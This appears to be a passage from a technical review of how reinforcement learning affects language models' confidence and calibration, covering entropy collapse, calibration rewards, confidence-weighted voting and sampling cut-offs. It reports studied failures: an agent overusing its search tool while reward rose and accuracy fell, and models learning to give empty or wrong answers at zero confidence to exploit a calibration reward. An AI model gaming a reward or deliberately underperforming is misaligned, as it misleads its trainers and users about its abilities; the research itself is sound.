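*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), an engineer's log of training runs on one or a few GPUs, describes both entropy collapse and entropy explosion in a single project, an agent that answers questions with a search tool. In the agent's first version, entropy collapsed at about step 30. Attempts to fix this led to an entropy explosion in versions two and three. Version four raised the upper clipping limit, but this wasn't enough. Version five added Clip-Cov, and entropy then swung up and down by shrinking amounts.

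Verma's success with Clip-Cov and the failed 7B run involved different models, tasks and settings, so they don't contradict each other. Both suggest watching more than entropy. For a run that collapses and then explodes, Verma advises checking the entropy, the spread of rewards and the response length. Yu and colleagues likewise recommend reading entropy alongside reward variance, length and whether responses end properly. In the 7B run, the length and the missing final answers clearly showed what had gone wrong.

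### What the experiments measured

Nearly all of these studies judge a method by the share of final answers that a program accepts. Some add pass@k or another measure of diversity. These scores don't distinguish between confident errors, hesitant errors and responses that reach the length limit, so the average could rise even if one of these became more common. For instance, the benchmark scores for KL-Cov and ERA don't show whether the models became less sure of their wrong answers, though preventing overconfidence is one of the reasons Kang and colleagues give for regulating entropy in classifiers.

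Harmful behaviour hardly appears in these experiments. The tasks are mostly mathematics problems, where a bad response gives the user a wrong number. An agent can take damaging actions in AppWorld, but Petrenko and colleagues report how many tasks it completed rather than how much harm it caused. A broader policy might even be riskier in such a setting, since entropy preserves unlikely actions whether they are useful or harmful.

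Verma records behaviour as well as accuracy. The search agent called its tool excessively when the reward didn't cover its behaviour, and in one run the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The remedy was to reward other good behaviour only when the answer was correct. Keeping entropy high would not have corrected a reward that encouraged the wrong behaviour.

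## Training experiments on confidence

Researchers who measured both confidence and accuracy found that training language models only for correct answers leaves them badly overconfident. A reward that also depends on the model's stated confidence corrects much of this overconfidence on the training task, but less on other tasks. Early work on image classifiers changed the training loss instead.

### Softer targets for classifiers

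The usual training target for a classifier is 100% for the right label, so raising that label's probability always lowers the loss. Label smoothing prevents this by lowering the target. In an example from Towards Data Science's *Label Smoothing*, the right label gets 91% and the others split the remaining 9% equally. With ten labels, the loss is then lowest when the right label's score is 4.5 (ln 91) above each of the others, and a larger gap increases the loss.

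The confidence penalty leaves the target at 100% and subtracts a multiple of the entropy from the loss. *Confidence penalty, annealing Gaussian noise and zoneout for biLSTM-CRF networks* (2018) writes the result as

loss = −ln p(right label) − β · H

and tries values of 0.1, 1 and 2 for β. The choice matters a great deal. If a network with ten labels can fit its training examples freely, the best probability for the right label is 99.96% at β = 0.1 and about 48% at β = 1.

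Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, took the confidence penalty from reinforcement learning, where it serves as the entropy bonus. They showed that it differs from label smoothing in the direction of a KL divergence. Label smoothing adds the divergence of the uniform distribution from the model's, which grows without limit as any label's probability approaches zero. The confidence penalty adds the divergence of the model's distribution from the uniform one, which can't exceed 2.3 nats with ten labels.

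Both methods improved strong existing models on six benchmarks without any retuning of other settings. Two benchmarks tested image classification (MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs), and the others covered language modelling, translation and speech recognition. These gains are in performance on new data, not in calibration. Neither method distinguishes inputs the model should find easy from those it should find hard, so a classifier that has learned to output 91% is still overconfident about a kind of image it gets right 70% of the time.

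### Overconfidence after RLVR

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems with GRPO. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so its confidence was high on nearly every problem.

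Accuracy rose too, so whether this counts as more overconfidence depends on the measure. Ma and colleagues measured the model's confidence in two ways, from its token probabilities and from a number it wrote after its answer. Besides the ECE, they computed a "positive" calibration error (PCE), which includes only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy. The averages below cover five sets of mathematics problems.

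| Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Written confidence, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Written confidence, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

The ECE fell for both token probabilities and written confidence, while the PCE rose for token probabilities but fell for written confidence. (Under the formula Ma and colleagues print, the PCE could never exceed the ECE, so they probably averaged over only the overconfident groups.) The clearest harm is that confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as AUROC fell on both measures and ended close to guessing for written confidence.

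Ma and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the reward, which depends only on whether the whole response is right. Any mixture of right responses gets the same reward, so their claim that the best policy puts all its probability on one right response is too strong. Still, nothing in the reward discourages a policy from doing so. They add that a network's scores change smoothly with its input, so extreme confidence on a training problem carries over to similar problems where the answer may be wrong.

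In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that GRPO itself is a separate cause of overconfidence. They trained models to predict the probabilities of random outcomes, such as the results of biological experiments, and rewarded them with the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule that should have taught them to state true probabilities. Models trained with PPO or RLOO learned to do so, but those trained with GRPO were highly overconfident.

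GRPO causes overconfidence by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a true chance of 80%, and the model samples two predictions, 80% and 90%. The 90% prediction scores 0.12 higher if the event happens and 0.69 lower if it doesn't, so on average it scores 0.04 lower (0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.69 ≈ −0.04). After division by the standard deviation, the higher-scoring prediction always gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however large the difference in score. The 90% prediction then has an average advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so training favours it.

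When Bereket and Leskovec removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, its predictions became well calibrated. Their explanation applies when all the responses to a prompt face the same random outcome. In mathematics the right answer is fixed and each response is correct or incorrect on its own, so their explanation doesn't account for what Ma et al. saw. Damani et al. and Tan et al. leave the division out when they train models to state their confidence, but Ma et al. keep it.

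### A reward for right answers and honest confidence

Damani and colleagues tested their reward, correctness minus the Brier score, in a training method they call RLCR. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, then analyzes what might be wrong, then states a confidence between 0 and 1.

The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The model saw eight paragraphs with each question. For a third of the questions, the researchers removed both paragraphs it needed, and for another third they removed one, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with nothing missing and on six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

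| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary RLVR with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Ordinary training produced a model with an ECE of 0.37 on HotpotQA. A model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence would have the same ECE, and nearly all of the trained model's stated confidences were between 0.9 and 1. Its ECE on HotpotQA was still lower than before training because it gave more right answers. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, ordinary training raised the ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

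Accuracy on HotpotQA was about one percentage point lower with RLCR, but the calibration error there nearly disappeared. On the other datasets, the ECE was seven times as high, and the improvement over the untrained model shrank from 0.50 to 0.19. The AUROC hardly changed, so RLCR's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well on unfamiliar tasks, even though the confidence values were wrong overall. A developer with some labelled answers from the new task could correct these values afterwards with a method like temperature scaling, which keeps their order. An AUROC of 0.68 is still modest, because when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one has the higher confidence roughly a third of the time.

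The written analysis improves calibration less than the reward does. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose to 0.09 and its average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113. When they asked the ordinary model to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The classifier in the table is a second seven-billion-parameter model, trained to judge the first one's answers. It did almost as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, but it requires running two models. In a second experiment, with 15,000 mathematics problems for training, the classifier did better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Both methods had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for ordinary training.

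A short supervised stage before RLCR also raised its AUROC in mathematics to 0.78. In this stage, Damani and colleagues trained the model on 500 of its own solutions, with analyses of the uncertainties added by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. However, accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone, as the model often reached the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

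RLCR also lowered the calibration error of two other models, OLMo-2-7B more than the newer Qwen3-8B. On HotpotQA, the ECE of OLMo-2-7B was 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with ordinary training, while that of Qwen3-8B was 0.23 and 0.36.

### Models that learn to give up

The proofs predict that a model rewarded only for calibration will learn to give wrong answers and state zero confidence in them. Damani and colleagues saw this when they took a model already trained to answer HotpotQA questions and continued its training using only the Brier score as the reward. It began to write empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

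The logarithmic score is also unsafe in theory, even when right answers earn an extra point. In a toy task, the model guessed the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. With the logarithmic reward, it learned to give an invalid answer at zero confidence nearly every time, while with the Brier reward it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. The same logarithmic reward caused no such collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% and the ECE was 0.07, both slightly worse than with RLCR.

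Tan and colleagues looked for this failure more systematically. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets with each of their rewards, and repeated part of the work on Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B. BigMath and DeepMath contain mathematics problems. "HotpotQA, reduced" leaves out two source passages at random, and its harder questions lack passages needed to answer them. The table gives the 3B model's accuracy in per cent.

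| Reward | Passes their test? | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, reduced, easy | HotpotQA, reduced, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Weakly | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Brier penalty alone | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness minus log score | No | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Correctness minus doubled Brier | No | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 65.1 |
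| Correctness minus scaled-down log score | Above 1/203 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 20.9 | 65.4 |
| Correctness minus Brier | Yes | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 65.0 |
| Brier-log hybrid | Yes | 31.7 | 29.2 | 61.1 | 19.2 | 64.4 |

The logarithmic score alone, which the table omits, also reduced accuracy to almost zero on every dataset. The doubled Brier penalty reduced accuracy more selectively. On the reduced HotpotQA set, the model lost 16% of its right answers to easy questions and 54% of those to hard ones. This pattern is expected in theory, because under this reward an honest attempt raises the expected reward only if its chance of success is above one half. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

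A reward that fails the test doesn't always do harm. The doubled penalty destroyed accuracy on DeepMath but made almost no difference on BigMath or the full HotpotQA. The HotpotQA result fits the theory, since the model is right about two times in three. The result on BigMath's hard problems doesn't fit, because the model kept attempting them even though it solves only a third. BigMath also contains many easy problems, and the model may have kept answering because answering usually earned a reward. Tan and colleagues don't establish exactly when the failure occurs.

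Passing the test doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. The hybrid reward passes, but on DeepMath it lowered the model's accuracy by 13 percentage points on hard problems and 20 on easy ones. The theorem describes the best policy, which training evidently didn't reach in that run.

Rewards that punish overconfidence more heavily generally produced less overconfident models. On BigMath, the 3B model was most overconfident when trained on correctness alone, and well calibrated when trained with the single Brier penalty or the hybrid. Qwen3-4B did not follow the general pattern on DeepMath, which Tan and colleagues attribute to its many badly formatted answers.

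A reward can also give credit for abstaining instead of scoring a stated confidence. Damani and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.1%, but when they asked the model to answer every question and state its confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31. Such a reward only trains a model to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below one half.

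### Confidence that starts in a narrow range

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. All three models almost always stated one of a few high confidence values, whether their answers were right or wrong. Fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5.

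They then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. The ECE fell, but the AUROC didn't improve during training, and the model still used only a few different confidence values for each question. The confidence values it used most moved closer to its average accuracy, but it didn't learn which answers should get lower confidence. Accuracy dropped by 39.1% between MATH500 and MinervaMath, a harder test set, while average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

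Wang and colleagues explain this with a formula for the gradient. If the model states confidence cᵢ with probability πᵢ, the push on that value's score is

πᵢ · (uᵢ − J)

where uᵢ is the expected reward for stating cᵢ and J is the model's current average reward. A rarely stated value gets only a small push, however good it is. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model states either 0.95 or 0.3. If it states 0.3 half the time, the push towards 0.3 is 0.106. If it states 0.3 only 1% of the time, the push is 0.004, about 25 times weaker.

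Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised stage that teaches the model to use the whole range before reinforcement learning begins:

1. Sample 50 responses to each training question and record the share that are right.
2. Give each response a target confidence halfway between that share and its own mark (1 or 0). On a question that the model solves 40% of the time, right responses get 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, which average out to 0.4.
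3. Select equal numbers of responses for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1, because the model solves many questions always or never.
4. Train the model to state the target confidence after every response, but to imitate the reasoning only of right responses.

Wang and colleagues tested this stage before five reinforcement learning methods. It lowered the average ECE and raised the average AUROC for all five, on eight mathematics benchmarks and on eight benchmarks of general reasoning, which played no part in training. The table shows two of the five. DCPO is Ma and colleagues' method.

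| Training of Qwen3-8B | Maths accuracy | AUROC | ECE | General accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.72 | 0.34 | 45.4% | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 64.2% | 0.73 | 0.32 | 43.9% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 46.4% | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.71 | 0.18 |
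| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.78 | 0.12 | 44.0% | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.85 | 0.10 | 44.8% | 0.73 | 0.17 |

The largest benefit is on unfamiliar tasks, where reinforcement learning alone had been weakest. The supervised stage isn't enough by itself, since it reduced the AUROC on general reasoning from 0.66 to 0.61. The combination also worked when the model expressed its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9 or as "low", "medium" or "high". With the words, though, the ECE on general reasoning fell only from 0.24 to 0.20. With Gemma 4 E2B, the extra stage cut RLCR's average ECE on six benchmarks from 0.23 to 0.12.

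The claim that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of confidence values is too strong as a general rule. In the table, RLCR without the extra stage raised the AUROC in mathematics from 0.72 to 0.82. Damani and colleagues also found that their RLCR model used the full range on HotpotQA, with many values between 0.4 and 0.8. This may be because they started with a base model and the missing paragraphs gave it clear reason to doubt its answers, whereas Wang and colleagues started with a finished reasoning model. Damani and colleagues got a weaker result with Qwen3-8B, the model Wang and colleagues used, which fits this explanation.

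### Separate signals for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues prove that if a model is overconfident, and its more confident responses are also more often right, then the update that best raises accuracy works against the one that best reduces calibration error. Making right responses more likely also raises the model's confidence, which is already too high. A single reward for both goals would therefore have to sacrifice some accuracy or some calibration.

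DCPO avoids this by splitting each response in two. The reasoning and answer get an advantage based only on correctness, and the tokens that state the confidence get a separate one based only on calibration. As in CalibSFT, the confidence target combines the response's own correctness score with the share of correct responses in its group, which makes the target less noisy than a single score.

On the five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO had an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. RLCR had almost the same ECE, 0.139, but an accuracy of only 56.5%. On AIME 2024, the accuracies were 41.6% for DCPO, 32.8% for RLCR and 40.0% for ordinary GRPO with a written confidence. The pattern was similar for programming. On LiveCodeBench v5, for example, DCPO solved 31.4% of the problems and RLCR 26.7%, with ECEs of 0.22 and 0.23. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, its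 average accuracy in mathematics fell to 57.3% and its ECE doubled to 0.258.

Other experiments found that a joint reward sacrificed little or no accuracy. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell by about one point on HotpotQA and hardly at all in mathematics. Wang and colleagues used the same model as Ma and colleagues and a version of the same training problems, and their RLCR model was slightly more accurate than the one with ordinary training. The effect on accuracy may depend on the training software and settings. Damani and colleagues also tried a form of separation, applying the Brier reward to a finished RLVR model but only to its analysis and confidence. This gave an ECE of 0.08 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.03 for the joint reward.

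DCPO's confidence reward penalises the absolute distance between the stated confidence and its target, which, as Tan and colleagues point out, isn't a proper score. Suppose 70% of a group's responses are right, and each response's target is the average of that share and the response's own mark (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Right responses then have a target of 0.85 and wrong ones 0.35. A model that can't tell right responses from wrong ones does best by always stating 0.85, although its true chance of being right is 0.7. With a squared penalty, it would do best by stating 0.7.

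Separating the signals and widening the starting range solve different problems, and a trainer can do both. Separation protects accuracy where a joint reward would reduce it. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, however, it didn't help confidence carry over to new subjects, as DCPO and RLCR had nearly the same ECE on general reasoning (0.32 and 0.31). CalibSFT brought both below 0.2, but it requires 50 sampled responses per question and another round of training.

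### The size of the models

Damani, Tan, Ma, Wang and their colleagues all tested calibration rewards on models with roughly two to eight billion parameters. None of their experiments compared the same reward across a wide range of model sizes, so the results don't show a trend that can be extrapolated to frontier models, the most capable systems from large developers. Kalai and colleagues included GPT-5 in their tests of penalties for wrong answers, but they changed the scoring and instructions without retraining the model. Developers may have used calibration rewards on frontier models without publishing the results.

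A calibration reward could work better or worse on larger models. A larger model may be better at recognising its own mistakes, which would make the reward more effective. It may also discover sooner that it can gain reward by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence, a failure that Damani and colleagues suspect depends on both model size and the data. Their smallest gain on HotpotQA came from Qwen3-8B, which already answered 61% of the questions correctly before the experiment. If models with more training start with a narrower range of confidence, a frontier model might need something like CalibSFT before a calibration reward could have much effect.

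## Using confidence to weight, stop or withhold answers

Using confidence to weight, stop or withhold answers helps only if wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones. This is often true on average, but it fails for some models and questions.

### Counting votes and weighing them

Majority voting, or self-consistency, samples several responses to a question and returns the most common final answer. It works when wrong answers are scattered. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a single response is usually wrong, but a vote over 100 responses is almost always right. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Think with Confidence* that voting over 512 responses raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the AIME 2025 contest from 68% to 82%. Voting fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, and extra samples then make that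 answer more likely to win.

A confidence-weighted vote adds up the confidence behind each answer. Suppose three responses give answer A at confidence 0.3 each, and two give answer B at 0.8 each. A wins the plain vote by 3 to 2, but B wins the weighted vote by 1.6 to 0.9. If the confidences are roughly accurate, B is more likely to be correct. But if A is correct and the model is confidently wrong about B, weighting replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Even a single response giving B at 0.95 would outweigh the three for A.

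Weighting votes by confidence makes little difference when all the confidences are similar. Three votes beat two unless the average confidence of the two is more than 1.5 times that of the three, which can't happen if every confidence lies between 0.9 and 1.

### Where the weights come from

The cheapest source is the model's own token probabilities. Fu and colleagues define the confidence at one position as

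C = −(1/k) · Σ ln pⱼ

where p₁ to pₖ are the k highest token probabilities. C is high when the model favours one token, because the other probabilities in the sum are then tiny. With k = 5, a model that gives its top token 99% and the next four 0.25% each has a confidence of 4.8. If it gives all five tokens 20%, its confidence is 1.6. The numbers aren't probabilities of being right, but a vote only needs relative weights.

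*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) points out that token probabilities are not always available for models accessed only through an API. Verbalized confidence avoids this problem because it is part of the text. Damani and colleagues trained their RLCR model to state calibrated confidence, then used the stated numbers to weight votes among its responses. Averaged over seven datasets, this weighted vote was more accurate than a plain vote, picking the single most confident response, or weighting votes by the likelihood of the text.

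A separate classifier can also supply the weights, but it has to be trained and run. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) trains a verifier that scores a response as the model writes it. In each of three cases, the verifier's score, averaged over 32 responses, usually rose during correct reasoning and stayed lower during incorrect reasoning. With Fu and colleagues' measure, the curves for correct and incorrect reasoning overlapped heavily.

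Confidence scores with a good AUROC aren't always useful for weighting votes. The scores may be lower on hard questions but similar for all answers to the same question, in which case the weighted vote gives the same result as the plain one. Such scores can still help decide which answers to withhold, because they differ between questions.

### Dropping weak responses and stopping early

As well as weighting responses, DeepConf, a method by Fu and colleagues, removes low-confidence ones from the vote. Average confidence over a long response can hide a short stretch where the reasoning breaks down, so DeepConf also measures confidence over windows of up to 2,048 tokens. It can score a response by its lowest-confidence window, the lowest-confidence 10% of its windows, or its last 2,048 tokens.

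It can also stop a response before it is finished:

1. The model writes 16 complete responses to the question, and each gets the confidence of its weakest window as its score.
2. The system sets a threshold that the top 10% of these responses meet. A cautious version sets one that 90% meet.
3. The model writes more responses, and the system stops each one as soon as its current window falls below the threshold.
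4. The completed responses that meet the threshold take part in a weighted vote. Sampling ends when one answer holds 95% of the total weight or the system has started 512 responses.

Fu and colleagues tested open reasoning models on four mathematics contests with 30 problems each. They generated 4,096 responses per problem, drew samples of 512 from these, and repeated each test 64 times. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Surest 10%" is a weighted vote among the 10% of responses with the highest confidence in their last 2,048 tokens. The last two columns show results for early stopping with the stricter threshold.

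| Model | Contest | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Surest 10% | Early stopping | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 78% |
| | AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 69% |
| | BRUMO 2025 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 70% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 | 77.6 | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 89.4 | 89.5 | 67% |
| | AIME 2025 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 53% |
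| | BRUMO 2025 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 56% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2024 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 80% |
| | AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 85% |
| | BRUMO 2025 | 86.7 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 83.4 | 73% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 92.0 | 76% |

(The early-stopping tests had their own plain votes. These were within half a point of the ones shown, except for GPT-OSS-120B on BRUMO, where the plain vote scored 83.8.)

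Weighting alone changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Keeping only the most confident 10% of responses added 6.5 points on average for DeepSeek-8B but about half a point for the two larger models. It lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT by four points, which Fu and colleagues attribute to confident errors. They suggest keeping 90% of responses in such cases, which mostly avoids the losses but gains little. With 30 problems, a change of three points is about one problem. The 64 repetitions don't reduce the uncertainty from having so few problems, because they all use the same ones.

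The token savings are more consistent than the accuracy gains. Even the cautious threshold saved 19% to 59% of tokens, with accuracy almost unchanged. But the plain vote in this comparison always used all 512 responses. It could also have stopped early once nearly all the responses so far agreed, so confidence may account for only part of the savings.

### Later comparisons

In tests from 2026, weighting votes by confidence added little accuracy, and filtering out low-confidence responses added somewhat more. In *Believe Your Model*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 responses to each question from four mathematics contests and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With an 8B DeepSeek model, a plain vote scored 73.1%, a weighted vote 73.3%, and a weighted vote among the half of responses with the highest confidence 74.8%. With Qwen3-32B, the scores were 73.9%,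 74.1% and 75.2%.

Keeping a fixed share of responses is crude, because some questions get many good responses and others few. Yang and colleagues therefore fitted two bell curves to the confidences for each question and kept the responses that belonged to the higher-confidence curve. This raised the scores to 76.6% and 75.8%. When confidence fell during a response, they also tried inserting a phrase that prompts the model to reconsider, which added another 0.6 and 0.3 points.

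*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) proposes weighting answers by how confidence changes over a response. This method improved on plain voting by 5.4%, on DeepConf with average confidence by 4.8%, and on DeepConf with the last 2,048 tokens and a top-10% filter by 1.7%. These figures come from a paper proposing a rival to DeepConf, but they too imply that average confidence adds little to a plain vote.

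The gains have been smaller outside mathematics and science questions. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* used DeepConf to choose actions for agents that carry out tasks on websites. On the WebArena-Lite benchmark, the best version completed 43.8% of tasks, compared with 43.2% for majority voting. On Online-Mind2Web, different versions completed between 18.3% and 24.7%, while asking a model to choose among the proposed actions gave 27.4%.

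### Withholding answers below a threshold

A system can withhold any answer whose confidence is below a threshold and say that it doesn't know, or pass the question to a person. Raising the threshold reduces the share of questions answered, called coverage, and should reduce the error rate among the answers given. For example, a model might answer correctly 90% of the time on the half of questions it is more confident about and 50% of the time on the rest. If it answers everything, 30% of its answers are wrong. If it answers only the more confident half, 10% are wrong, but it also withholds correct answers to a quarter of all questions.

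A plot of error against coverage shows every such trade-off. If confidence doesn't indicate whether an answer is right, the curve is flat, and withholding answers makes the system less useful without lowering the error rate on the answers it gives. A steeper curve means that confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

Damani and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of this curve on HotpotQA. The table compares sources of confidence by AUROC. The error rates come from the AUROC and the accuracy, assuming that the confidences of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Every row except RLCR uses answers from the model trained with ordinary RLVR. If no answers are withheld, about 37% of that model's answers and 38% of RLCR's are wrong.

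| Source of confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | Estimated error at 50% coverage | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number written after ordinary RLVR | 0.50 | 37% | 0.50 |
| Probe on the final layer | 0.55 | 34% | 0.53 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 26% | 0.58 |
| Number written by the RLCR model | 0.69 | 25% | 0.68 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.72 | 22% | 0.60 |

Even with RLCR, a quarter of the remaining answers would be wrong, and about half of the withheld answers would have been right. Token probabilities do best on HotpotQA despite an expected calibration error of 0.36, because a threshold depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. They lose this advantage on other tasks. For a model trained and tested on mathematics, token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.52, far below the separate classifier's.

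The developer still has to choose the threshold. If the estimates are calibrated, the developer can base it on how harmful a wrong answer would be. Conformal methods can instead set it using labelled questions, with a guarantee that holds when new questions resemble those. Neither approach is safe when nearly all the confidences are high. Before calibration training, the models that Wang and colleagues examined rarely stated a confidence below 0.5, so a system with that threshold would have withheld almost no answers, however many were wrong. Developers could raise the threshold, but the models used so few distinct confidence values that a small increase might withhold a large share of the answers.

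### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Sampling rules apply a similar idea to single tokens by treating a low probability as a sign that a token is bad. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely tokens that together make up a share p of the probability. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's, so the cut-off rises when the model is confident.

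Top-p, top-k and min-p sampling differ most when the distribution is flat, as it is at high temperature. Suppose ten reasonable tokens have 6% each, and 40,000 poor ones share the remaining 40% equally. To reach 95%, top-p must keep about 35,000 poor tokens, and it draws one of them 37% of the time. Top-k with k = 50 keeps only 40 poor tokens and draws one less than 0.1% of the time. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 removes all the poor tokens, because it cuts everything below 0.6%, a tenth of the highest probability.

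*Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p, claims that min-p consistently produces better and more varied text than existing methods, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the evidence and found that the original analysis had left out a third of the human ratings, all for sampling without a cut-off. They compared min-p with the two alternatives on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 comparisons. After they corrected for the number of tests, it was significantly better in only one, which compared its quality with that of sampling without a cut-off at a temperature of 3.

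Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine models, in versions before and after instruction training, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used 31 temperatures and six settings for each cut-off rule. When each method had the same number of settings to choose from, min-p did no better than the others. After they changed the prompt format at the request of min-p's developers, min-p did better for 2 of 12 models.

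In a second study by the developers, people preferred min-p in some high-temperature conditions. But these conditions scored lower overall than others in the study, so a user who wants good text would do better to lower the temperature. The cut-off protects against incoherence at high temperatures, where it is most likely, but not against confident errors, because all these rules keep the most likely token. Min-p may even remove the right alternative. If a wrong token has a probability of 90% and the right one 6%, min-p at 0.1 keeps only the wrong one, while top-p at 0.95 keeps both.

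### When wrong answers are as confident as right ones

A model can confidently give contradictory answers to the same question, and at least one of them must be wrong. Damani and colleagues tested for this by averaging the confidence for each distinct answer to a question and adding up the averages. Since only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 1. For RLCR, the total was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often above 1 on unfamiliar datasets, and it was higher still after ordinary RLVR. A confidence-weighted vote can still pick the right answer if that answer is among the confident ones and has more votes. A confidence threshold may let both answers through, so a user could get either one depending on which response is sampled.

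Reinforcement learning can worsen the problem by making errors more alike. In *Adapter Thickets*, Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026) compared votes over 160 responses before and after RLVR with GRPO. They trained small added matrices (LoRA adapters) on 2,000 mathematics problems. They also tried splitting the problems among 16 adapters and voting over their combined responses. The table shows averages across five sets of mathematics and logic problems and three runs.

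| Model | Change in single-response accuracy | Vote before RLVR | Vote after RLVR | Vote of 16 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +7.3 points | 51.3% | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.0 | 63.8% | 59.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.7 | 69.5% | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.7 | 55.6% | 51.5% | 57.0% |

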